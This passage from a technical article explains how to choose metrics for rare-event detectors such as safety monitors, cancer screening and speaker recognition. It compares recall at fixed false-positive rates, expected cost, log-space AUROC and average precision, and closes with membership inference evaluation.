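The five invented operating points from the cost calculation show how much else changes along the curve:

| False-positive rate | Recall | Flags a day | Precision | Recall / false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 60% | 70 | 86% | 60,000 |
| 0.01% | 80% | 180 | 44% | 8,000 |
| 0.1% | 88% | 1,088 | 8% | 880 |
| 1% | 93% | 10,092 | 0.9% | 93 |
| 10% | 98% | 100,088 | 0.1% | 9.8 |

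Because prevalence plays no part in the metric, a good value can go with terrible precision, as in the 1% row.

Setting a limit also involves no explicit costs, but any limit implies something about them. The 0.01% row has the lowest expected cost in the table only if a miss is as bad as roughly 5 to 112 false alarms. An operator who thinks a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms should not compare detectors at 0.01%.

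Recall at one false-alarm rate is also a poor guide to recall at another. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested monitors that combine a language model's internal activity with its visible text. At false-alarm budgets of 5% and 10%, a monitor for high-stakes requests caught 64% and 74% of positives, respectively, and one that predicts refusals caught 72% and 78%. An operator with a budget of 0.01% learns almost nothing from these figures, because recall could fall slowly or sharply between 5% and 0.01%.

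An overall false-positive rate can also hide a much higher rate for one group of users. Suppose 1% of the harmless conversations in the running example are about computer security, and all 100 daily false alarms fall on them. The overall rate is still 0.01%, but the rate for security conversations is 1%. Gao suggests that an operator could instead limit the false-positive rate of the worst-affected group. This requires enough test cases from each group, and several groups in Gao's data had too few.

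### When a miss is the hard constraint

If the operator cannot accept more than a certain share of misses, it makes sense to fix recall and minimize false alarms. With ρ as the lowest acceptable recall,

false-positive rate at ρ = min F(τ) over all thresholds τ with R(τ) ≥ ρ

Of the five operating points above, the strictest with at least 90% recall has a false-positive rate of 1% and a precision of 0.9%. These values are the detector's false-positive rate and precision at 90% recall. Both use the same threshold, but precision also depends on prevalence.

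GitHub used this kind of constraint for a system that looks for passwords and access keys accidentally published in code. According to GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production*, the engineers added a language model to remove false alerts and rejected any version that reduced recall by more than a preset amount. Among the versions that passed, they chose the one that removed the most false alerts, which was 95% in offline tests. GitHub does not give the preset amount, so outsiders cannot judge how many real passwords and keys the filter might hide.

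The false-positive rate at fixed recall can quickly show that a detector is not ready for use. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) tests probes that detect when a language model is about to use a software tool incorrectly. At 90% recall, the average false-positive rate was about 34% for probes on later layers of models with 70 billion parameters, and 50% to 60% for models with about 8 billion. A probe with a 34% rate would interrupt about a third of correct tool calls.

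Precision at fixed recall is easier for a reviewer to interpret, as long as the evaluator uses a realistic prevalence. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to find early cancer in images of the esophagus, with precision at 90% recall as one of its metrics. The test set had 23,176 images without cancerous changes and 3,232 with them, a ratio of about 7 to 1. The organizers repeatedly drew small samples of the positive images to match the 100 to 1 ratio they expected in practice.

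The correction would lower the precision of a detector with a 5% false-positive rate and 90% recall from about 72% at the original ratio to about 15% at 100 to 1. Even most of the competition's better entries had low precision at the realistic ratio.

Metrics at fixed recall depend heavily on the positives that are hardest to detect. If 10% of the test positives are harmless conversations that annotators mislabeled, a detector can reach 95% recall only by flagging some conversations that look harmless. Its false-positive rate may then be very high, even if the detector is excellent. A target of 80% recall would be much less sensitive to such mistakes.

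### When a share of the flags must be right

An operator with a precision target can build the target into the metric:

recall at precision q = max R(τ) over all thresholds τ with precision(τ) ≥ q

In the running example, the 0.01% row has 44% precision, just short of a 50% target. Of the five points, the best one that meets the target is the 0.001% row, so recall at 50% precision is 60%. Recall at 40% precision is 80%.

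Guéneau, Celisse and Delange (2026), in *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification*, prefer recall at a fixed precision to recall at a fixed false-positive rate for work such as fraud detection. They argue that the limit should apply to the share of flags that are false (one minus precision), because when positives are rare, even a tiny false-positive rate can produce far more false flags than true ones. They also define an average of recall over a range of such limits, for researchers who do not want to choose just one.

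The argument is sound for a service whose prevalence is known and steady. But the metric depends on prevalence, which is a serious drawback when comparing published results. If harmful conversations were ten times as common in the running example, the 0.01% row would have 89% precision, and recall at 50% precision would rise from 60% to 80% with no change in the detector. On a test set with equal numbers of positives and negatives, flagging everything gives 50% precision, so every detector has 100% recall at that target.

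### When reviewers have a fixed number of slots

Suppose reviewers simply read the k highest-scoring cases each day. If T of those are positives and the day's traffic contains P positives in all, then

recall at k = T / P

precision at k = T / k

In the running example, reviewers can read 500 conversations. The detector flags 180 conversations at the threshold in the 0.01% row and 1,088 at the threshold in the 0.1% row, so the threshold that flags 500 lies between them. The reviewers therefore find between 80 and 88 of the 100 harmful conversations, which is a recall of 80% to 88% and a precision of 16% to 18%.

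Precision and recall both have ceilings that don't depend on the detector. With 100 positives and 500 slots, precision cannot exceed 20%. When positives outnumber slots, recall cannot reach 100%. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) presents a method for ranking safety monitors' alarms so that auditors can find the false ones, which are the positives here. In its test, 638 of 4,054 alarms were false. Auditors who read the top 5% would see about 200 alarms, so even a perfect ranking could find only about a third of the false ones. The method found 42% more false alarms within that 5% than an earlier method did, which is a useful comparison because both face the same ceiling.

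Reading the top k conversations keeps the workload constant but lets the threshold vary daily. On a quiet day, reviewers read further down the list, into conversations with lower scores. If an attack brought 1,000 harmful conversations in one day, reviewers could find at most half of them. A fixed threshold would hold recall roughly steady, but the queue would grow beyond what reviewers could read.

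Top-k results from a small test set do not carry over directly to a large service. The top 500 of 10,000 test cases is the top 5%, while the top 500 of a million conversations is the top 0.05%. The evaluator should choose k to cover the same share of cases as in the service, and match the prevalence too, or calculate the expected numbers from recall and the false-positive rate.

### The likelihood ratio

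The last column of the table of operating points is the positive likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = R / F

The positive likelihood ratio is the factor by which a flag multiplies the odds that a case is positive, which is 8,000 in the running example. The ratio suits developers who supply a detector to many services, because each service can multiply it by its own odds of a positive case to predict the detector's precision there.

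The ratio of recall to false-positive rate is a poor metric to maximize, since it usually keeps rising as the threshold becomes stricter. A detector that caught 1% of positives at a false-positive rate of 0.0001% would have a ratio of 10,000, higher than the running example's, despite missing 99% of positives. The ratio is also infinite when a test produces no false alarms, which often happens with strict thresholds and few negatives. Reports should therefore give recall alongside it.

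The likelihood ratio can also differ between groups. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* mentions an exercise test for heart disease with a ratio of 17.0 in people with systolic blood pressure of 100 to 140, and 3.8 in people with higher pressure. Using one group's ratio for the other would give a badly wrong estimate of precision.

### Expected cost and the NIST detection cost function

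Expected cost is the right metric when the operator can say how many false alarms a miss is worth. The best-known version comes from speaker recognition, where a system decides whether a given person is speaking in a recording. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has run evaluations of such systems since 1996. In the plan for its latest round, NIST (2024) starts from the same expected cost that gives a false-positive budget, with C_miss and C_FA as the costs of a miss and a false alarm. NIST then divides it by the cost of the best policy that ignores the recordings altogether, which is either to accept every speaker or to reject every speaker. With rare positives the best such policy is usually to flag nothing, at a cost of C_miss × π. The division then leaves

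normalized cost = (1 − R) + β × F, where β = (C_FA / C_miss) × (1 − π) / π

The normalized cost is 0 for a perfect detector and 1 for a detector that is no better than flagging nothing. If a miss in the running example is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, β is about 10, and the normalized cost is 0.20 for the 0.01% row, 0.13 for the 0.1% row and 1.02 for the 10% row. At the threshold in the 10% row, the service would be slightly worse off than with no detector, despite 98% recall.

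The score depends so strongly on β that results from different evaluations are not comparable. For its 2020 challenge, NIST set both costs to 1 and prevalence to 5%, and *OpenSVBench* (2026), a newer benchmark for speaker recognition, uses the same values. The 2024 plan also sets both costs to 1, but averages the results for prevalences of 1% and 0.5%. *The SVASR System for Text-dependent Speaker Verification (TdSV) AAIC Challenge 2024* (2024) describes a contest that still used NIST's values from 2008, with a miss ten times as costly as a false alarm. A system with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would get these scores:

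| Settings | Prevalence | Cost of a miss in false alarms | β | Normalized cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST 2008 | 1% | 10 | 9.9 | 0.20 |
| NIST 2020 | 5% | 1 | 19 | 0.29 |
| NIST 2024 | 1% and 0.5% | 1 | 99 and 199 | 1.59 |

The same operating point is reasonably good under the 2008 settings but worse than having no detector under the 2024 settings, so readers need to know β to interpret a cost. In the running example, assigning equal costs to misses and false positives would give a β of 9,999, and even the detector with a false-positive rate of 0.01% would score 1.2.

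The cost also depends on how the threshold is chosen. NIST asks for scores that are log-likelihood ratios and calculates an "actual" cost with the threshold at log β, which is the best choice if the scores are accurate. It also calculates a minimum cost, using the threshold that gives the lowest cost on the test. *ASVspoof 5* (2024), a competition to detect fake speech, calls this an "oracle" threshold because finding it requires the right answers. The minimum cost shows how well the scores separate the two kinds of case. An operator has to set the threshold without the right answers, so the actual cost is the one that applies in use.

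### The weighted error for Google's Gemini probes

Google DeepMind faced a more complicated version of this problem, because its probes for cyberattack requests make different kinds of false alarm. Some fall on ordinary traffic, such as coding questions. Others fall on hard negatives, here harmless security questions that closely resemble attacks. In January 2026 Kramár and colleagues combined the error rates from their various datasets into one number:

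weighted error = Σ wᵢeᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here eᵢ is the error rate on dataset i and wᵢ is its weight:

| Kind of error | Weight |
|---|---|
| False alarm on ordinary traffic | 50 |
| Miss | 5 |
| False alarm on a hard negative | 2 |

They want to almost never flag ordinary prompts, but they accept flagging an occasional hard negative. They also write that "true negatives are very rare", but they must mean positives.

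The weights make a percentage point of false positives on ordinary traffic count ten times as much as a percentage point of missed attacks, but 1% of ordinary traffic is far more prompts than 1% of attacks. If we consider only these two groups, minimizing 50F + 5(1 − R) means lowering the threshold as long as each extra percentage point of false positives brings at least ten points of recall. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, an operator who considered one miss as bad as 1,000 false alarms would make the same choice. At 1 in a million, the same weights would make a miss as bad as 100,000 false alarms. Anyone who borrows the weights for another service should work out what they imply at that service's prevalence.

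Kramár and colleagues chose the thresholds on validation data that contained only short ordinary prompts and short attacks. The weight of 2 on hard negatives therefore affected only the test scores they used to compare detectors, not the thresholds.

The researchers first gave misses a weight of 1. This produced fewer false alarms but so many misses that they raised the weight to 5 and published the earlier results in an appendix. With a weight of 1, the probe they chose for further study had a false-positive rate of 0.21% on short ordinary prompts and missed 17% of short attacks. With a weight of 5, those rates were 0.7% and 9%. In the running example, a weight of 1 makes a miss as bad as about 200 false alarms, compared with 1,000 for a weight of 5.

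The change also altered the ranking. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from first place to eighth when misses counted for less, although it made the same errors in both cases because it classifies without a threshold. A basic attention probe rose from ninth to third, even though it missed 92% of attacks hidden in very long prompts. A single weighted score can hide a failure that large, so the separate error rates need to appear next to it.

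The team used another set of weights in an automated search for better probe designs: 200 for false alarms on ordinary short prompts, 40 for those on long prompts, 6.7 for those on cybersecurity questions and 4 for misses. The search also minimized the largest weighted error instead of the average, so a design could not make up for a very bad result on one dataset with good results on the others.

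### Partial area under the ROC curve

Kramár and colleagues also tried hard limits on the false-positive rate, but found them confusing because scores jumped when a detector crossed a limit. Averaging recall over a range of limits smooths out such jumps. The result is the partial AUROC. For limits from 0 to p,

partial AUROC = (1/p) × ∫ R(F) dF, from F = 0 to F = p

where R(F) is recall at false-positive rate F. (Some authors leave out the division by p.) *Exploring Self-Supervised Audio Models for Generalized Anomalous Sound Detection* (2025), on detecting faulty machines by their sound, uses p = 10%. It calculates the area by comparing the positives only with the highest-scoring tenth of the negatives, so the result is the chance that a random positive outscores a random member of that tenth.

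Partial AUROC gives equal weight to equal widths of the false-positive-rate axis, which is a problem for rare events. Over a range from 0 to 1%, 90% of the weight falls on rates above 0.1% and 99% on rates above 0.01%. If the budget is 0.01%, almost the whole score comes from thresholds that the operator would never use. In the running example, joining the operating points with straight lines on a logarithmic plot gives a partial AUROC of about 91%, which is close to the recall at a false-positive rate of 1% and well above the 80% recall at the budget.

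A logarithmic axis gives equal weight to each tenfold range:

log-space AUROC = (1 / ln(b/a)) × ∫ R(F)/F dF, from F = a to F = b

The range from 0.001% to 1% spans three tenfold ranges, and each contributes a third of the score. The running example's result is about 82%, which is much closer to recall at the budget. The lower limit *a* must be above zero because a logarithmic axis never reaches zero. The chance level also depends on the range. For rates from 0.1% to 10%, it is about 2.15%, as *Scaffold-Aware Generative Augmentation and Reranking for Enhanced Virtual Screening* (2025) calculates for a metric used in drug research.

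In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used this range to compare Anthropic's detectors of bioweapons requests because they found recall at a single false-positive rate "too noisy". Half of the weight falls on false-positive rates above 1%, and none on rates below 0.1%. Rates this high are easier to justify because the harmless test prompts included many borderline ones, and the researchers expected far fewer false alarms on ordinary traffic. An operator who needed a rate of 0.01% on prompts like those in the test would still have to choose a lower range.

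A metric averaged over false-positive rates often agrees with one measured at a single rate. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) trained probes to require several suspicious passages before flagging a conversation, so that one alarming word would not be enough. They report gains of about 36% in recall at a 1% false-positive rate and 17% in log-space AUROC. The two metrics agreed so closely that the researchers used only log-space AUROC for most of the paper.

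Log-space AUROC is a good compromise for choosing between detectors while the budget is still vague, but it does not determine how to run the detector. *Combining Biomarkers by Maximizing the True Positive Rate* (2019) favors maximizing recall at one fixed false-positive rate, partly because this produces a rule that a doctor can apply.

### Choosing which rates to report

A common objection to recall at a fixed false-positive rate is that the rate is arbitrary. This is fair when a researcher picks 1% out of habit, and the problem is worse when the researcher picks the rate after seeing which one favors a new method. The objection is much weaker when the rate comes from a deployment's false-positive budget. That budget is still uncertain, often by a factor of ten, so it makes sense to report recall at the budgeted rate, at one rate above it and at one below.

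The detector in the running example has recalls of 60%, 80% and 88% at false-positive rates of 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1%. Suppose a rival has recalls of 30%, 70% and 95% at the same rates. The rival is worse at the budget of 0.01% and below it, but would be better if the operator could accept ten times as many false alarms. Recall at a single rate would not show this. If one detector has higher recall at all three rates, the exact budget probably does not matter to the choice.

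*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) compares monitors at thresholds that flag 1% of a set of ordinary chatbot prompts, then repeats part of the analysis at rates from 0.1% to 10%. Researchers who report several rates still need to name a main one in advance, because they could otherwise emphasize the most flattering result.

The choice of metric should also start from the decision. *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke et al., 2022) recommends that medical imaging researchers write down the relevant features of their problem, such as how rare the positives are, before they select a metric. The table below does this for rare-event detectors, with values for the running example.

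| What the operator needs to do | Metric | Depends on prevalence? | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay within a false-positive budget of 0.01% | Recall at that false-positive rate | No | 80% |
| Miss no more than 10% of positives | False-positive rate at 90% recall | No | 1% |
| Miss no more than 10% and know how often flags are right | Precision at 90% recall | Yes | 0.9% |
| Keep at least half of the flags right | Recall at 50% precision | Yes | 60% |
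| Fill 500 review slots a day | Recall and precision in the top 500 | Yes | 80–88% and 16–18% |
| Predict precision at services with different prevalences | Likelihood ratio, next to recall | No | 8,000 at 80% recall |
| Trade misses against false alarms at 1,000 to 1 | Normalized expected cost | Yes | 0.13 at the best threshold |
| Compare detectors before the budget is settled | Recall at three rates, or log-space AUROC | No | 60%, 80% and 88%, or about 82% |

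## What AUROC, average precision, F1 and accuracy hide

Many papers on detectors report AUROC, average precision, F1 or accuracy instead of a metric tied to a false-positive budget. These metrics are convenient because nobody has to choose a false-positive rate first. But each still gives some errors more weight than others, and when positives are rare, that weighting can give the worse detector a higher score.

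### Two detectors that change places

Suppose two detectors, A and B, score the same conversations. For both, the scores of harmless conversations follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores of harmful conversations have mean 2.5 and standard deviation 1 under A, and mean 3 and standard deviation 2 under B. Because B's scores for harmful conversations are more spread out, some are far above the harmless scores while others fall within the range of the harmless scores.

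AUROC, the chance that a random positive outscores a random negative, depends on the difference between two independent normal scores. That difference is itself normal, and its variance is the sum of the two variances. If μ and σ are the mean and deviation of the positives' scores, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x, then

AUROC = Φ(μ / √(σ² + 1))

This gives Φ(2.5/√2) = 0.961 for A and Φ(3/√5) = 0.910 for B, so A looks clearly better.

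To find recall at a 0.1% false-positive rate, first set the threshold τ so that 0.1% of the negatives score above it. For a standard normal distribution that is 3.09, and it is the same for both detectors. Recall is then the share of positives above the threshold:

recall = Φ((μ − τ) / σ)

For A this is Φ(−0.59) = 28%, and for B it is Φ(−0.045) = 48%. The same two steps give the rest of the table:

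| False-positive rate | Threshold | Recall of A | Recall of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 3.72 | 11% | 36% |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 28% | 48% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 57% | 63% |
| 10% | 1.28 | 89% | 80% |
| 50% | 0 | 99% | 93% |

At the running example's budget of 0.01%, both detectors raise about 100 false alarms a day, but A catches 11 of the 100 harmful conversations and B catches 36.

The ROC curves cross at a threshold of 2, where both detectors have 69% recall and a false-positive rate of 2.3%. Detector A is better at all higher false-positive rates, which make up almost 98% of the horizontal axis. Its whole lead in AUROC therefore comes from thresholds that would produce more than 22,000 false alarms a day. False-positive rates up to 0.1% make up a thousandth of the axis, so they can add at most 0.001 to AUROC.

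### Accuracy

Accuracy is the share of all cases that the detector classifies correctly. On the chatbot service, a detector that never flags anything is right about all 999,900 harmless conversations, so its accuracy is 99.99%. The running example's detector makes 120 mistakes a day (20 misses and 100 false alarms), so its accuracy is slightly lower, at 99.988%, even though it is the only one of the two that catches any harmful conversations.

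Compared with never flagging, each true flag adds one correct decision and each false alarm removes one, so a detector improves accuracy only if more than half of its flags are right. Accuracy gives misses and false alarms equal weight, but few operators consider them equally bad.

Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of negatives that the detector correctly leaves unflagged. It gives only 50% to a detector that never flags, but it can favor flagging too much. It equals (1 + J)/2, where J is Youden's J, so like J it favors the 1% operating point in the running example, despite the thousands of false alarms.

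### F1

F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × true flags / (all flags + all positives)

For the running example this is 160 / (180 + 100) = 0.57. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless conversations, the same detector at the same threshold would score 0.89. The best threshold also changes with the test set, as the five operating points show:

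| Prevalence | F1 at 0.001% FPR | at 0.01% | at 0.1% | at 1% | at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | **0.71** | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.75 | 0.88 | **0.89** | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.94 | **0.96** | 0.94 |

A developer who tunes for F1 on a balanced test set would choose a false-positive rate of 1%, a thousand times the rate that maximizes F1 at the real prevalence.

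Even with the right prevalence, F1 implies a trade-off between misses and false alarms that its users may not have intended. Suppose the operator lowers the threshold a little and the detector flags more cases. By the second form of the formula, F1 rises only if the share of positives among the new flags is more than half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.71, this means more than 35% of the new flags must be right, or fewer than two additional false alarms for each additional true flag. An operator who considers a miss as bad as 1,000 false alarms should accept far more false alarms per true flag.

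### Average precision

Average precision is the mean of the precisions at each positive when cases are ranked from highest score to lowest. The precision at a positive is the precision of flagging every case from the top of the list down to and including that positive. If there are three positives and they rank first, third and tenth, the precisions are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/10, and the average precision is 0.66.

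A perfect ranking scores 1 at any prevalence, but a random one scores about the prevalence itself, which is 0.5 on a balanced test set and 0.0001 in the running example. For detectors A and B, numerical integration over the normal distributions gives:

| Prevalence | Average precision of A | Average precision of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.32 |

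Detector A scores higher than detector B on a balanced test set but much lower at the prevalence seen in the service, though neither detector has changed.

Brabec and colleagues demonstrated this kind of reversal in 2020 with two detectors whose ROC curves cross. The detector with the higher average precision at a prevalence of 1 in 10 had the lower average precision at 1 in 1,000. They showed a similar reversal for F1. The result for average precision is more surprising because it covers all thresholds, so one might expect it to depend less on the test set. They also pointed out that a researcher could choose a prevalence at which a favored method scores higher.

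A change in prevalence cannot reverse the ranking of two detectors if one has the higher ROC curve everywhere, because at any given recall that detector has fewer false alarms and so higher precision. If the curves cross, the remedy is to calculate the metric at the prevalence expected in use, or to plot it against prevalence.

Choosing by average precision at the right prevalence gives the right detector here, but average precision is still a poor measure of performance at a fixed false-positive budget. Over 90% of B's average precision of 0.32 comes from false-positive rates below 0.01%. An operator with a budget of 0.1% would therefore judge B almost entirely by thresholds stricter than the one it would use.

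### The dispute over precision-recall curves

A common rule in machine learning is to use AUROC when the classes are balanced and average precision when positives are rare. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) makes an influential case for precision-recall curves. It simulates two detectors with the same AUROC of 0.8 but different average precision. Only the first ranks some positives very high. Recall can be calculated exactly from the score distributions. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, the first detector catches 18% of positives and the second catches 0.4%.

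Their other argument is that someone reading a ROC plot may not notice a large drop in the share of flags that are correct. The weaker detector has an operating point with 50% recall and a 16% false-positive rate. With 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives, about 75% of its flags at that point are correct. With 10,000 negatives, only about 25% are, but the point on the ROC curve stays in the same place.

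Saito and Rehmsmeier also found that AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) ranked two programs in opposite order on real data. They tested programs that search a genome for microRNA genes, using worm data with 111 positives and 13,444 negatives. RNAmicro had the best AUROC, 0.886, but an AUPRC of only 0.054. MiRFinder had an AUROC of 0.772 and an AUPRC of 0.106, about twice RNAmicro's.

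Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) replied in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* that these problems do not make AUROC wrong. They simulated three detectors on data with 1%, 10% and 50% positives. Each detector's AUROC stayed the same, so rarity does not inflate it, contrary to a common criticism. The area under the precision-recall curve changed drastically, and subtracting the random baseline, dividing by it or rescaling did not remove the effect. They agree that the full AUROC misses differences at low false-positive rates, and suggest using partial AUROC to measure them.

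The sharpest criticism of the rule comes from McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. They proved that the two metrics average the same quantity with different weights. Let t be the score of a randomly chosen positive, F(t) the false-positive rate with the threshold at t, and flag rate(t) the share of all cases above t. Then

AUROC = 1 − average of F(t)

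average precision = 1 − (1 − π) × average of [F(t) / flag rate(t)]

Dividing by the flag rate gives more weight to false alarms at strict thresholds, where the detector flags few cases.

A second theorem gives the improvement in each metric when a harmful conversation swaps places with the harmless one ranked directly above it. In the running example, any such swap raises AUROC by about 0.00000001. A swap between ranks 1 and 2 raises average precision by 0.005. If the swap instead moves the 93rd harmful conversation from rank 10,001 to rank 10,000, average precision rises by only about 0.00000001, which is less than 1/500,000 of the gain at the top.

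McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between AUROC and average precision should depend on which mistakes matter, and that rarity alone is not a reason to prefer average precision. They searched over 1.5 million papers and found 424 that claimed it was. Of these, 167 cited no source for the claim, and another 135 cited only papers that did not make the claim.

Average precision can also favor one group over another. If positives are much rarer in one group, most high scores belong to the group where positives are common, so improvements in that group raise average precision most. In one simulation, with prevalences of 5% and 1%, researchers repeatedly shuffled the scores slightly and kept the best of 15 versions. Choosing by average precision improved results for the 5% group and worsened them for the 1% group, while choosing by AUROC improved both. The evidence from four real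 datasets was weaker. The bias grew with the gap in prevalence, but results were mixed where prevalences were similar.

If harmful requests are more common in one language than another, a team that selects a misuse detector by average precision may neglect the language where they are rarer. The team would notice only by checking the results for each language.

Saito and Rehmsmeier are right that AUROC can hide large differences at low false-positive rates, and McDermott and colleagues are right that average precision is not better in general. McDermott and colleagues' theorem also explains why average precision reflects those differences only sometimes. It divides the false-positive rate by the flag rate, which depends on prevalence. With detector A's threshold at 3.09, the flag rate is 14% on a balanced test set and 0.1% at the real prevalence of 1 in 10,000, so the division multiplies the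 false-positive rate by about 7 and about 970, respectively. Average precision therefore gives extra weight to very low false-positive rates only if positives are rare in the calculation, and most research test sets contain far too many positives.

The practical advice from McDermott and colleagues is less convincing than their theorems. They recommend AUROC when misses are much worse than false alarms, whatever the prevalence, because the threshold will then be low. But the best threshold depends on both the prevalence and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. In the running example, even if a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the best threshold gives a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, and performance at rates that low barely affects AUROC. They recommend average precision when false alarms are a serious problem and fairness between groups is not a concern, which fits more rare-event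 detectors than their paper implies.

Researchers still follow the old rule of preferring average precision when classes are imbalanced. In *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance*, Altman (2026) looked for a rare heart condition in electrocardiograms and chose average precision as the main metric, partly because of the imbalance and partly because screening acts on the highest-ranked recordings. The second reason is better. The final detector's average precision of 0.595 could suggest that it is mediocre, while its AUROC of 0.950 could suggest that it is excellent. The final test had only 14 positives, so each has a fourteenth of the weight in the average precision, and the 0.595 is very rough.

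### A metric without prevalence

Nikolopoulos (2025), in *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, objects to F1 because its best threshold moves as positives become rarer, even if the detector stays the same. In one set of simulations it rose from about 0.55 to 0.99, on a scale from 0 to 1, as prevalence fell from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million. He proposes "rare-event-stable" metrics, for which the best threshold stays put. The main one is

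M = R / (wF + 1 − w)

where R is recall, F is the false-positive rate and w, between 0 and 1, sets how much false alarms matter. Prevalence does not appear, so rarity changes neither the score nor the best threshold.

But the number of alarms depends on prevalence and traffic, and M includes neither. With w = 0.5, M is highest at the running example's 1% operating point, which produces 9,999 false alarms a day. If harmful conversations became a hundred times rarer, M would still be highest there, and reviewers would read about 10,000 conversations to find at most one harmful one. Minimizing expected cost would lead the operator to tighten the threshold. With a miss as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the best of the five false-positive rates falls from 0.1% to 0.01%. Some of the movement that Nikolopoulos counts as instability is therefore the right response to harmful conversations becoming rarer.

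He answers that a miss may do more damage as events become rarer, roughly in proportion to 1/π. That may be true for a bank regulator, since a default among very safe borrowers is alarming in itself. But it is hard to see why one harmful conversation would do a hundred times more damage because such conversations were a hundred times rarer.

An operator can still get a suitable threshold by adjusting w. In an application to credit defaults, Nikolopoulos obtains w = 0.05 from a cost ratio of 1 to 20, but w = 0.99 for a lender that can act on only 3% of cases. For the running example, w must be between about 0.991 and 0.9997 to make the 0.01% operating point the best of the five. If traffic doubled and the number of reviewers did not, the operator would have to raise w again. A w that changes with workload is not the stable preference that Nikolopoulos wants, and a false-positive budget can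 set the same threshold in units that people understand.

The paper's formula for F1 leaves out misses, so its proof that F1 breaks down is unsound, although the drift in its simulations is real. The paper also reports that AUROC approaches 1 as positives become rarer, but rarity cannot cause this when the score distributions are fixed, because AUROC does not depend on prevalence.

### How membership inference changed its metrics

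Privacy researchers changed their standard metric for membership inference attacks, which test whether a particular example was in a model's training data. An attack scores each example and labels those above a threshold as members, so members are the positives. Researchers use these attacks to measure how much a model reveals about its training data, and until about 2021 they mostly judged them by balanced accuracy or AUROC.

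*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) argues that average metrics such as accuracy don't show whether an attack can reliably identify anyone. It compares two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else, and the other is right 50.05% of the time for every user. Both have an accuracy of 50.05%, but the first seriously violates some people's privacy and the second is useless.

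A simple real attack had the same problem. Models usually make smaller errors on examples they were trained on, so the attack labels an example a member if the model's error, or loss, is low. Against a model trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, its balanced accuracy was about 60%. But among the 1% of examples with the lowest loss, which the attack ranks as the most likely members, only 48% were members. Among the 1% with the highest loss, all were non-members. The attack was good at recognizing non-members, which raises balanced accuracy as much as recognizing members does.

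Carlini and colleagues recommended recall at very low false-positive rates, such as 0.1% or 0.001%. They preferred this to precision because nobody usually knows what share of the candidates are members. They then tested earlier attacks again, along with a new one called LiRA (Likelihood Ratio Attack). LiRA trains many "shadow" models, half of them with the example in question and half without it. It fits a normal distribution to the confidence of each half, then calculates which distribution better explains the confidence of the model under attack. These were some of the results on CIFAR-10:

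| Attack | Balanced accuracy | Recall at 0.1% FPR | Recall at 0.001% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low loss | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adjusted for the difficulty of each class | 59.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Adjusted for the difficulty of each example | 56.3% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| Confident guesses on unusual examples only | 53.5% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 2.2% |

Researchers who chose among the four earlier attacks by accuracy would have discarded the one with the best recall at 0.1%, because it had the worst accuracy.

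Carlini and colleagues also asked researchers to publish the whole ROC curve with logarithmic scales on both axes. The horizontal scale makes room for low false-positive rates, and the vertical scale shows the difference between catching 0.1% and 1% of members, which matters for privacy. The format is just as useful for other rare-event detectors. On a linear plot ten centimeters wide, the curves of detectors A and B cross about two millimeters from the left edge. On a logarithmic horizontal axis running from 0.001% to 100%, they cross almost seven centimeters from the edge, so the range where B leads takes up most of the plot's width.

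The move away from AUROC was only partial. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) used LiRA on language models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, training over 4,000 reference models to do so. They kept AUROC as their main metric because recall over a wide range of false-positive rates is harder to show compactly, but they also published logarithmic ROC curves. When they trained each model for a single pass over the amount of data that a standard rule prescribes for its size, AUROC stayed below 0.7. One model trained for a single pass over less data than the rule prescribes reached 0.753.

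When Hayes and colleagues trained a 140-million-parameter model for ten passes over the same data, the AUROC of their membership inference attack rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the tenth. At small false-positive rates, however, recall was lower after later passes than after earlier ones. Someone who saw only AUROC would conclude that every kind of leakage had grown, and would need the ROC curves to see that the attack had become worse at identifying a few members with high confidence.

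Hayes and colleagues also examined the 1,000 examples that LiRA scored highest after one pass, and 713 were members. With about 7 million members and as many non-members, that is a recall of 0.01% at a false-positive rate of 0.004%. The precision of 71% depends on the equal mix of members and non-members. If only one candidate in ten were a member, the same rates would give a precision of about 22%.

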